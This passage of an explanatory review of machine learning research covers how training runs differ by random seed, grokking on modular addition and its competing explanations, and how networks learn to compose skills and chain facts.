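All the restarts of a Qwen2.5 model began with the same lower layers, which had already learned from a huge amount of text. The smaller model scored 39.5% on MMLU before the researchers damaged it. The experiment therefore measures how reliably a model recovers an ability from a small amount of suitable data, rather than how reliably it first acquires that ability. Full training involves more randomness, because every layer starts out random, but it also gives the model far longer to overcome a bad start. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Zhao and colleagues call for tests with models trained from scratch.

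The full training runs available so far look much steadier than the restarts. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared the fifty Pythia runs on eight standard tests. Accuracy was broadly consistent across seeds for models of the same size, and they identified only two outliers, both with sudden spikes in training loss. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds at 3 billion parameters. The final MMLU scores of the ten models trained by Madaan and colleagues had a standard deviation of about half a point.

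But none of these results rules out clusters near a threshold. All the Pythia models still scored at chance on four of the eight tests, as did the ten 7-billion-parameter models on the letter version of MMLU, and seeds can hardly differ on an ability that no run has learned. Madaan and colleagues did observe the jump at 13 billion parameters, but in only one run. Ten runs of that size, trained past 800 billion tokens, would be a much better test.

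Averages can also hide differences between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how closely two seeds of the Pythia models agreed on individual questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was about 0.5, even though the total scores were similar. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found a split over string copying among the smaller models, which the averages also hide.

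Luck may matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The predictions of larger models diverged for a period, then became more alike again late in training, while those of the smallest models never did. But agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones, and an ability that few tokens depend on could still vary between runs without much effect on average agreement.

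### Reading a plot with one run per size

In a plot with one run per size, a success proves that a network of that size can learn the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. In the worked example, the medium-sized network fails in more than half of its runs, even though it can learn the task.

If each of five small models had a 30% chance of success, all five would fail 17% of the time, compared with only 3% if each had a 50% chance. So a long run of failures followed by a long run of successes is good evidence that the chance of success rose from low to high as models grew. It doesn't show whether the chance rose within one step in size or over several, and the size at which the first success appears depends partly on luck.

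Developers can't afford to train 200 copies of a large model, but they could learn a lot from a few extra runs at the sizes on either side of an apparent jump. If three runs fail just below the jump and three succeed just above it, a gradual change in the odds becomes hard to believe. Even if the chance of success were 45% below the jump and 60% above it, that result would occur less than 4% of the time.

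## Modular addition and generalisation long after memorisation

In the long-addition experiments, some networks handled new lengths and others never did. A single network learning modular addition can show both outcomes in one training run. It first gets all its training sums right and nearly all other sums wrong. Then, sometimes after a thousand times as much training, it gets the other sums right too.

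Modular addition is addition on a clock face. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. Researchers usually replace 12 with a prime such as 113, so that 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 71 comes after 70. Researchers train it on some of the pairs and test it on the rest.

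### A million steps of training

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first of these experiments. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on tables for twelve operations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Accuracy on the training half approached 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to approach 100%. By then the network had gone through its training examples about 110,000 times. The researchers named this late generalisation grokking.

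Modular division is closely related to clock addition. If the symbols are arbitrary, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 gives the same table as adding modulo 96, with the symbols renamed, and dividing them gives the same table as subtracting modulo 96.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects, using around 25–30% of the table. In this range, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data raised the median time to generalisation by 40–50%, so removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. The time to memorise the training examples hardly changed. With much larger shares, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose together. On another operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

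They also found that networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, needed less than half as much data to generalise as networks trained with most other changes to training. But the million-step run had no weight decay, which is a problem for some later explanations.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a trained network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using weight decay and 30% of the table, or about 3,800 sums. The finished network adds a and b in three steps:

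1. It represents each number as a position on a circle, using cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
2. It adds the two angles with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and a matching one for the sine.
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c equals a + b, or differs from it by a multiple of 113.

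On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. Nine hours is 270 degrees and five hours is 150, which makes 420. That is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2 o'clock without a separate step to subtract 12.

With k = 1 and base 113, one circle barely separates neighbouring answers, since the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

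A sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing those five frequencies from the output brought performance down to chance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. This is unusually complete evidence of how a network performs a task.

### Three phases of one training run

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures to look for them in earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss, which keeps only the five frequencies in the output, measures how well the rotation algorithm works alone. The excluded loss, which removes only those frequencies and uses the training sums, measures how well the network does by memorisation.

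| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Level | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and here it was also one training step. During the second phase, the network gradually shifted from memorised answers to rotation, while its loss on both seen and unseen sums stayed flat. The sudden improvement came in the third phase, when weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. Until then, the memorised part had presumably been giving confident wrong answers to unseen sums and outweighing the rotation algorithm.

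All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this jump, because each answer is a single token and the continuous loss also drops suddenly. Nor can a lucky random seed, since the network grokked with all five. As in sparse parity, slow progress preceded the jump. But the progress measures depend on frequencies that the researchers found in the finished network, so no one could have used them to forecast the jump. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to predict when it will happen.

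### The cheaper circuit

The three phases describe the delay but do not explain why a network with a perfect training score should keep changing. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay. In their account, training minimises

prediction loss + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where λ is the strength of weight decay. After the network gets every training example right, it can still lower the prediction loss by raising the scores of the right answers, which makes it more confident. Higher scores usually require larger weights, and these raise the second term. A circuit that gets high scores from small weights therefore has an advantage, and they call such a circuit efficient.

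"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" argues that grokking needs a general circuit that is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn. The paper tested this by simulating two fixed lookup tables, one that was right everywhere and one that was right only on the training examples. The strength of each table was the product of two weights, as in the two-weight model of sparse parity, so a small starting value delayed its growth. The simulation reproduced grokking. When the general table was less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, there was no delay.

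The theory also led to new predictions. Memorisation needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, whereas a general rule does not. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the general rule. If a network has already grokked and then trains on fewer examples than this critical number, it should go back to memorising.

This "ungrokking" did occur. Test accuracy dropped from near-perfect to near zero when the reduced training set fell below a certain size. As predicted, that size was the same for different strengths of weight decay. Near the critical size, the two circuits might also both contribute to the output, which would give middling accuracy. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums and found at least six clear cases, one of which levelled off at 83%. These cases are weaker support for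 the theory because they were rare and the theory allowed for them without requiring them.

This explanation predicted an effect that nobody had seen before, which few explanations of sudden jumps have done. It also clearly distinguishes algorithms from separate facts. If the answers follow no rule, as with the birthplaces of invented people, there is no general circuit more efficient than memorisation, so there is no reason to expect grokking.

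The main difficulty with Varma and colleagues' explanation is that grokking also happens without weight decay, as it did in the original division run. They accept that the explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits. They also do not explain why the general circuit is slower to learn.

### A late change of features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a reason for the slow start. A network's features are the quantities it computes internally from the input. If the weights w stay close to their random starting values w₀, the output is approximately

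f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f(w₀, x) describes how the output changes with each weight. In this "lazy" regime the network only reweights the features it started with. That can be enough to fit the training examples, but random features are rarely suited to the task. Good performance on unseen examples has to wait until the features themselves change.

The researchers controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a number α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the training data, so the features hardly change. The theory predicts that a smaller α will shorten the delay, and it did. In the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, the delay almost disappeared when α was 0.15.

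The delay should also disappear if the network's features suit the task from the start. Kumar and colleagues tested this with labels that the untrained network's features fitted well, moderately badly or very badly. The network generalised at once on the first set, grokked on the second and never generalised on the third.

They also produced grokking modulo 23 without weight decay, and the overall size of the weights grew during training, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had earlier induced grokking in image, language and molecule tasks and linked it to the size of the weights. In the image task, Kumar and colleagues eliminated the delay by changing α without changing the size of the starting weights. Large starting weights probably matter because they make a network lazy. Nam and colleagues similarly attribute grokking to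 a bad starting point, which one can avoid by using smaller starting weights or larger target values.

The two explanations are compatible. A lazy start could explain why the general circuit develops slowly, and weight decay could be what pushes the network towards it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines them in a mathematical model in which training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then moves much more slowly towards one with better features.

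However, late generalisation does not always depend on a change of features. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, where the features never change. They suggest it can arise in any model whose training balances error against complexity.

### When rounding errors stop learning

A third explanation starts from the softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If the right answer has score z_y, its probability is e^(z_y) divided by the sum of e^z over all answers. Computers usually store these numbers with 24 binary digits, so adding less than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves it at 1. When the right answer's score is more than about 16 above every other score, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1 and the loss to exactly 0. Training on that example then no longer raises the right answer's score.

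Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse and argue that it explains why many networks never grok without weight decay. Once a network has memorised its training examples, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to multiply all its scores by a constant. This doesn't change its answers, but it delays more useful changes and eventually causes the collapse.

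They tested the two parts of this claim separately. Storing numbers with more digits postponed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further. They also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. Networks whose test accuracy had stayed at chance without weight decay then grokked, even though their weights kept growing.

Removing the part of each gradient that only scales the existing weights up or down allowed the network to generalise with no initial period of memorisation. On one task, it reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. This suggests that weight decay works partly by counteracting the growth in the network's output scores.

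The explanation fits networks trained on squared error less well. Squared error penalises scores that overshoot, so the scores don't grow endlessly, and shallow networks trained on it grok without weight decay. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings. They also say that the suddenness of grokking needs further analysis.

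### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, go back to weight decay and try to calculate how long the delay lasts. Let V be the sum of squared weights, with V_mem its value at memorisation and V_post its value for the general solution. The delay should then be proportional to

(1/γ) · ln(V_mem / V_post),

where γ is the rate at which V shrinks. The reasoning is that after memorisation there is little gradient left to oppose weight decay, so V falls exponentially until it is small enough for the general solution. If V_mem is six times V_post and V shrinks by 0.14% per step, this takes about 1,280 steps. Doubling the ratio raises it only to about 1,775, but halving γ doubles it.

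In basic gradient descent, γ is at least about the learning rate times the strength of weight decay. Across 293 runs on three tasks, the researchers confirmed that the delay varied inversely with both, with R² values of 0.92 and 0.97. In 15 runs on sparse parity, V grew instead of shrinking, and there was no delay. A version of the formula that uses only information available at memorisation predicted the delay with an average error of 35%.

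The formula does worse at explaining differences between similar runs. For ten runs that differed only in their seed, the paper lists delays of 800 to 1,400 steps, with a mean of 1,000. The calculated delays average 1,251 steps, and their correlation with the measured delays is about 0.02. Some of the mismatch arises because the measured delays are recorded to the nearest 200 steps, but the calculation used shrinkage rates fitted to the same runs, which should have improved the match.

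The amount of training data is a bigger problem for the formula. The runs in that table used half of all sums. Nanda and colleagues used the same learning rate and weight decay with 30% of the sums, and their network generalised about 8,600 steps after memorising. With γ at its nominal 0.001, the formula gives that delay only if V_mem is over 5,000 times V_post, whereas Truong and colleagues measured ratios between 7.5 and 28.5. The law allows for an unknown constant factor, but that factor would have to change a lot with the share of data.

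Truong and colleagues also prove that grokking requires V_mem to be larger than V_post, but the proof assumes weight decay, so it does not cover the runs in which weights grew while the network grokked. The formula gives an infinite delay when there is no weight decay, yet the original division network eventually generalised without any. The formula is best understood as an estimate of how quickly weight decay acts when it is the main cause of grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) likewise concludes that weight size and grokking are correlated but that the causal link is unclear.

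### Removing the delay but keeping the jump

Grokking combines a sudden improvement with a delay after memorisation, but the sudden improvement can also happen without the delay. When Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on enough of the addition table, the losses on seen and unseen sums both stayed high for a while and then fell sharply together. This was not grokking, because the networks had not memorised the training sums first.

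The delay also depends on how easy the training examples are to memorise. The usual set-up has 113 inputs, one for each number. Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, which made memorising harder. Accuracy on seen and unseen sums then rose together, without weight decay. Conversely, Miller and colleagues induced grokking by adding irrelevant inputs.

The training loss distinguishes grokking from other jumps during training. In grokking, it is already low when performance on unseen examples improves. In sparse parity with fresh examples at every step, or in tasks where a network has to find the right attention pattern, the training loss stays high and then drops. Explanations of grokking concern the wait after memorisation, so they don't necessarily apply to these other cases.

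### Text that a model reads about once

Large language models see most of their training text only about once, so their loss on each new batch is mostly a loss on unseen text. Kumar and colleagues point out that grokking is impossible with unlimited data, because training and test loss are then the same. Language models do see some text more than once, since web text contains duplicates and developers sometimes repeat good sources. Grokking is more plausible on this repeated text, or when a model trains repeatedly on a small set of examples, as in experiments where small transformers learned to combine two facts.

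Varma and colleagues give another reason for caution. Modular addition has a memorising solution and a general one, with nothing useful in between, but predicting text draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else. The circuits for these skills probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly a model learns them. Even if a model learned some of them by grokking, its average performance could still improve gradually.

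In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The researchers examined ten checkpoints, most about 120,000 training steps apart, and compared the model's loss on samples of its training text with its answers to benchmark questions in mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry.

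The researchers counted a training text as memorised once its loss fell below a cutoff and stayed within 0.05 of its final value at every later checkpoint. They chose the cutoffs so that 20–25% of the texts in each subject would qualify. In a check on the chemistry texts, they tried cutoffs from 1.5 to 2.0. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of at least 14–22%, depending on the cutoff. A text could therefore count as memorised when the model's predictions were stable but far from good enough to recite it.

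The researchers then grouped the memorised texts by the checkpoint at which they counted as memorised, and the benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them consistently. They paired groups of texts with groups of questions on similar subjects. In four mathematics pairs, the model began answering the questions consistently 120,000, 365,000, 370,000 and 485,000 steps after memorising the texts. The researchers call this local grokking. They say that global grokking, in which a model memorises most of the data together and later improves on most test examples together, does not occur in language-model training.

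The method makes these lags hard to interpret. The shortest is a single interval between checkpoints, so the true delay could be much shorter. Each question group contains the questions that the model began to answer consistently at the same checkpoint, so the group's average score is bound to rise around that point, even if the model's overall progress is smooth. Similarity between a group of texts and a group of questions also doesn't show that learning the texts led the model to answer the questions.

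Li and colleagues found that the model kept changing internally after its loss on a group of texts had levelled off. Different texts in the same subject came to follow more similar routes through the experts. The similarity of these routes tracked benchmark accuracy closely, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 in absolute value, while training loss tracked it poorly. These figures come from at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both drift steadily will correlate even if they are unrelated. A second model, with 55 million parameters, showed the same pattern. These results are reasonable evidence of hidden progress, but they don't establish grokking, because hidden progress also occurs without it.

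The study therefore doesn't establish grokking of the kind seen in modular addition. The researchers acknowledge that the loss on a text can level off before the model has ever seen it, and that earlier work might have called this generalisation. Solving a benchmark problem also differs from predicting the next token of a web page, so a model could learn to predict the page long before it could solve the problem, without memorising anything. A more direct test would compare the loss on texts the model had trained on with the loss on similar texts it had not. If the model were grokking, a gap between the two losses would open early in training and close much later.

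## Skills that need several learned parts at once

Some tasks, unlike modular addition, need several abilities that a network learns separately, such as drawing a triangle and colouring it blue, or recalling who someone's wife is and when she was born. Combining such abilities to do something that none of them does alone is called composition. It could produce sudden jumps because the network fails at the whole task until it has learned every part. The effect resembles all-or-nothing scoring, but its cause is inside the network.

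### Drawing a small blue triangle

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied composition in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed one circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. The model received these three choices as binary digits, so it could not fail by misreading a written prompt.

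The 5,000 training images covered only four of the eight combinations: a large red circle, and three objects that each differed from it in one property (a large red triangle, a large blue circle and a small red circle). The paper once lists the small circle as blue, but only red fits its other descriptions. Of the four held-out combinations, the small blue triangle differed from the nearest training example in two properties, and the other three differed in one.

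The researchers trained classifiers to judge shape, colour and size, then multiplied the probabilities the classifiers assigned to the requested properties. The model first learned the combinations in the training data, then those that differed from them by one property, and finally, quite suddenly, the small blue triangle. It drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the 4th pass through the training data, but its colours were strongly biased towards red, the more common colour in training, until about the 10th pass. Blue appeared in the combinations that differed by one property around the 20th pass, and in small triangles only around the 40th.

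Multiplying the scores for the separate parts made the rise look steeper, since adding them for the same images showed smooth improvement. But the colour classifier's score alone also stayed low until late in training. The model learned colour last, and this determined when it could succeed at the full task.

Okawa and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Suppose a task needs n parts, and at every training step the network has the same small chance q of acquiring each part it still lacks. After t steps it has all n parts with probability (1 − (1 − q)^t)^n. With q = 0.01, this probability rises as follows:

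| Parts needed, n | Step at which it reaches 10% | Step at which it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 229 |
| 3 | 62 | 335 |
| 10 | 157 | 454 |
| 100 | 376 | 682 |

In any single run of this model, the ability switches on in one step, when the last part arrives. The average over many runs rises much less abruptly. With ten parts, it takes about 160 steps to reach 10% and about 300 more to reach 90%. The wait to reach 10% is longer than the climb from 10% to 90% only when a task needs more than about 50 parts. The model also assumes that each part arrives all at once. If the last part instead improves gradually, the whole ability does too.

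The images do not quite fit this account. In the simple model, a network that has learned to make objects blue can do so in any combination. The real network drew blue objects in some new combinations around the 20th pass but needed about twice as much training to draw a small blue triangle. It apparently also had to learn how to apply a familiar colour to an unfamiliar object.

The training data also has to show the parts separately. In another experiment, the only small objects in training were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on a missing combination did not correct this error. The order of learning was broadly the same, with one exception, in a test on photographs of faces that used gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties.

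### A threshold in the pairs a model has seen

A model can sometimes infer a combination it has never seen from combinations it has seen. For example, training text in which men walk, lawyers walk and men jump gives it some evidence that lawyers can jump. Percolation theory, which physicists use to study how connections spread through a material, describes when there are enough links among the seen combinations to support such inferences.

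A graph can represent what the model has seen, with a dot for every object and every property and a line for every pair seen together. When there are few lines, the dots form many small clusters. As lines are added at random, one cluster grows to include a large share of the dots. If there are E objects and K properties, and a fraction p of the possible lines is present, a line that arrives at a property leads to about pE further objects, and each of those leads to about pK further properties. Every two steps therefore multiply the number of dots reached by about p²EK. If this is below 1, the cluster stops growing, and if it is above 1, the cluster keeps growing. The threshold is p = 1/√(EK), which corresponds to √(EK) lines. For 900 objects and 400 properties, that is about 600 of the 360,000 possible pairs.

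In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2025), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues applied this theory to small transformers that learned an artificial language. The standard version of the language had 900 objects and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. Any object could take any property in its class, but the training sentences showed each object with only 15% of them. The researchers trained the models to write sentences, unscramble shuffled ones, and write sentences that contained given words.

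The model learned the language in three phases. It learned grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy at matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects rose from almost zero to perfect. The loss on all three tasks dropped too, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create this jump. For several thousand steps, its accuracy at matching objects with descriptive properties stayed slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, then climbed to 30–35%. The researchers estimate that memorised pairs alone could have given at most 20%, so the model must have been inferring pairs it had never seen.

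For this language, √(EK) is about 4,025 pairs. The number of pairs seen grows with training, so the climb should begin at a step proportional to √K when the number of objects is fixed. Lubana and colleagues varied K from 14,800 to 38,800, which should delay the start by a factor of 1.6. When they divided the training steps by √K, the starting points of the curves lined up, both for accuracy and for the probability given to valid properties. As they had expected, learning to match verbs did not depend on K. The starting point for unscrambling sentences about properties moved in proportion to K^1.5 rather than √K, a factor of 4.2 over the same range, and the researchers do not explain why.

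The theory predicts absolute timing less well. About a quarter of the 128 sentences in each training step described a property, so training would have covered 4,025 different pairs after roughly 130 steps, long before the climb began. The model may need several exposures to each pair. If it needs four, as the researchers assume elsewhere, a rough calculation puts the threshold near step 7,000, which is the right order of magnitude. But the same calculation then gets the scaling wrong, predicting a delay of about 2.3 over the range of K instead of 1.6.

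Percolation predicts that ability starts to improve steadily at the threshold, rather than jumping to a high level. Just above the threshold, the largest cluster grows from almost nothing, in proportion to the number of extra lines. Accuracy also rose gradually after the transition, roughly with the logarithm of training time.

### Chaining two facts

The facts "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the year Barack's wife was born. To answer without writing out the intermediate step, a model has to identify Michelle internally and then look up her birth year. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts of this kind. There were 2,000 entities with 20 facts about each, and the model saw all 40,000 facts individually. It also saw two-fact chains built from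 95% of the facts, about 7.2 chains per fact, but never saw the other 5% in a chain during training.

After about 14,000 steps, the model got over 99% of its training examples right but had never scored above 9.2% on new chains built from the 95%. It became almost perfect on these after roughly 50 times as much training, which is a case of grokking. The researchers describe accuracy as improving throughout that period, so this was more a long, late climb than a jump. On chains built from the other 5%, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

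Wang and colleagues traced both results to where the network stores its facts. The lower layers look up the first fact and pass on the entity in the middle, here Michelle. The upper layers look up the second fact. Information passes through the layers only once, so a fact stored only in the lower layers can't be used in the second look-up. The network needs another copy in the upper layers, and that copy lowers the training loss only if the fact comes second in some training chain.

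The same explanation accounts for the delay. If there are A single facts and φ chains for each, memorising everything means storing A(1 + φ) items, while chaining needs at most two copies of each fact, or 2A. At φ = 7.2, memorisation takes at least four times as much storage, so weight decay eventually favours chaining. As expected, raising φ sped this up, while enlarging the dataset at the same φ did not. At φ = 18, accuracy on new chains reached 96.7% before training accuracy had levelled off, and the delay almost disappeared. The maximum φ in this set-up is about 19, so the training data then contained around 95% of all possible chains.

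A second task supports the explanation. When the model had to compare two entities, for example by age, it could look up both facts side by side in the lower layers, so it didn't need a second copy of them. It then learned to compare even entities whose facts it had seen only on their own. But *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes part of the account. In a transformer that reuses the same weights in several layers, familiar chains followed the same internal path before and after grokking. This suggests that grokking fits memorised facts into an existing path instead of building a new one.

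### What the second look-up needs

Experiments that change the training data show that the second look-up is the bottleneck. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), Ye, Yao and colleagues removed certain facts from the second position in every training chain. The model then failed on exactly the new chains that needed those facts second, although it could still use them first. Facts that came second more often in training became usable in that position earlier.

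Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got around the problem without adding any chains to the training data. They showed the model each single fact a second time, with a placeholder in front that moved it to the position where the second look-up happens. In a smaller version of Wang and colleagues' task, accuracy on chains of facts that the model had seen only individually rose from near zero to perfect. This worked only if the facts that appeared in training chains were also shown in the new format, which apparently connected the two groups. Without any training chains, the model could not chain facts at all.

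Changing the architecture also helps. Wang and colleagues improved results on the withheld 5% by sharing weights between layers, which makes the same stored facts available twice. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) found that transformers that run the same layers repeatedly can chain combinations of facts that ordinary transformers struggle with. Repeating the layers more times after training allowed longer chains, but too many repetitions made the predictions worse.

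Longer chains of facts can produce very steep thresholds in the amount of training data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Their basic training set of 20,000 questions was enough for two-fact chains.

| Training questions | Accuracy on three-fact chains | Accuracy on four-fact chains |
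|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | – | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | – | 100% |

These figures are averages over three seeds. The answer is a single name, so multiplying the chances of several output tokens cannot explain the jumps. The number of possible questions matters more than the number of facts in each one. With 20 relations to choose from at every link, there are 800,000 possible three-fact questions and 16 million four-fact ones. With only one relation allowed at each of the first two links, the model learned four-fact chains from the basic 20,000 questions. Introducing shorter chains first also reduced the data needed.

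These thresholds may depend on when training stopped, because some runs that look like failures might have succeeded with more steps. The runs lasted 20,000 or 40,000 steps, while Wang and colleagues' model needed hundreds of thousands to master two-fact chains. More data also made learning faster. With 400,000 three-fact questions, accuracy reached 100% by step 5,000, when the run with 200,000 questions was still at 10%.

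Increasing model size has not produced a similar jump in the ability to combine facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, including who their friends and enemies were. The models answered up to 97% of questions about single facts correctly. On questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born, accuracy was about 1% at both 124 million and 774 million parameters. Adding statements that combined two facts about some of the people to the training text raised accuracy for those people to between 54% and 76% in the formats that worked, but never improved it for anyone else. The researchers suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

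*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models fail to combine steps that they can do separately. This failure rate was no lower for the version of Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters than for the one with 70 billion. Writing out reasoning first reduced it, from 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 18% for its o4-mini. Written steps avoid the storage problem because each look-up can start again from the bottom layer.

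### One fact that unlocks many inferences

Learning a single new fact can sometimes let a network combine many facts it already knows. For example, suppose two maps have the same scale and orientation, but their positions relative to each other are unknown. The distance and direction from one town on the first map to one town on the second would be enough to work out the distance and direction between any other two towns on the maps.

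*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) models this situation with a simple network. Every entity a has a position x_a, every relation has a displacement r, and a fact that links a to b requires x_a + r = x_b. Following two relations in sequence means adding their displacements. The answer to such a combination is determined only if every set of positions that fits the training facts gives the same answer. Otherwise, further training on the same facts cannot settle it. The pattern of facts also sets how quickly the network learns an answer that is determined.

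In one experiment, networks learned two separate sets of entities that used the same relations. On average, they correctly answered at most one of 80 questions that required facts from both sets. Rydel then added one fact linking the sets. After 30,000 more passes through the data, the networks correctly answered 78 to 80 of the questions, while copies trained without the link still answered at most one. The theory predicted when this improvement would happen without being fitted to the observed curves.

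Adding one fact took the networks from almost no correct answers to nearly all of them, but this improvement was not sudden in training time. Networks with one layer of weights needed a median of 24,082 passes to reach 72 correct answers, and those with three layers needed 2,250. Most networks also temporarily lost some facts they had already learned. The main limitation is that these networks are linear and combine relations by addition, so chaining is built in. A transformer has to learn how to chain, and one linking fact would not supply the missing copies in its upper layers.

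The number of layers also matters in transformers. Yao and colleagues found that the required depth grows in proportion to the length of the chain. But more layers do not always help. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to draw a picture from pixel coordinates. They changed one weight at a time and counted how often a vision-language model still recognised the object. By this measure, reusable internal structure peaked at a particular depth for each picture and was lower in shallower and deeper networks. This structure also depended on which connections remained after pruning. Three standard pruning methods scored zero, while a method that removed neurons with near-identical activity scored above zero with the same number of weights.

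This suggests that a network can fit its training data without organising it into reusable parts. But the score measures how well a picture survives damage, and a network with many redundant weights could score well without such parts. The study did not test whether the networks could make new combinations or whether an ability appeared suddenly.

### Counting combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, ask how fast a language model should improve at combinations of skills as it grows. They avoid the question of what happens inside the network by making three assumptions:

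- The model's excess loss (the part above the floor) follows the usual scaling laws, so it roughly halves when parameters and data both grow tenfold.
- Each piece of text needs k skills, drawn at random from a large set.
- Multiple-choice questions about a text can measure whether the model understands it, and the average loss on these questions closely tracks the excess loss.

A model's mistakes could still be concentrated on a few skills. But because each text needs a random set of skills, a small set of misunderstood texts cannot cause a high error rate on many skills. If the model fails on 10% of texts and each text needs eight skills, the theory implies that its error rate is at most about 31% on at least 80% of skills.

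The argument extends from single skills to combinations by joining texts in random pairs. Suppose that a tenfold increase in scale cuts the share of misunderstood texts from 10% to 5%. After the increase, at most 10% of the pairs contain a misunderstood text, which matches the share of single texts misunderstood before it. If each text uses k random skills, each pair uses 2k, which can also be counted as k random pairs of skills. The guarantee that applied to single skills at the smaller scale therefore now applies to pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends it to groups of four.

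With 10,000 skills there are over 400 trillion possible groups of four, far too many for the training text to contain. If a model does well on even a tenth of them, it must be handling combinations it has never seen. The theory puts a lower limit on performance but does not explain how the model does this. Because it treats skills as random, it also leaves out the obstacle in two-fact chains, where success depends on the position in which a particular fact appeared. The theory does not predict a sudden jump in performance either. Arora and Goyal write that "slow emergence" is the more accurate term, because performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale.

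### When composition improves gradually

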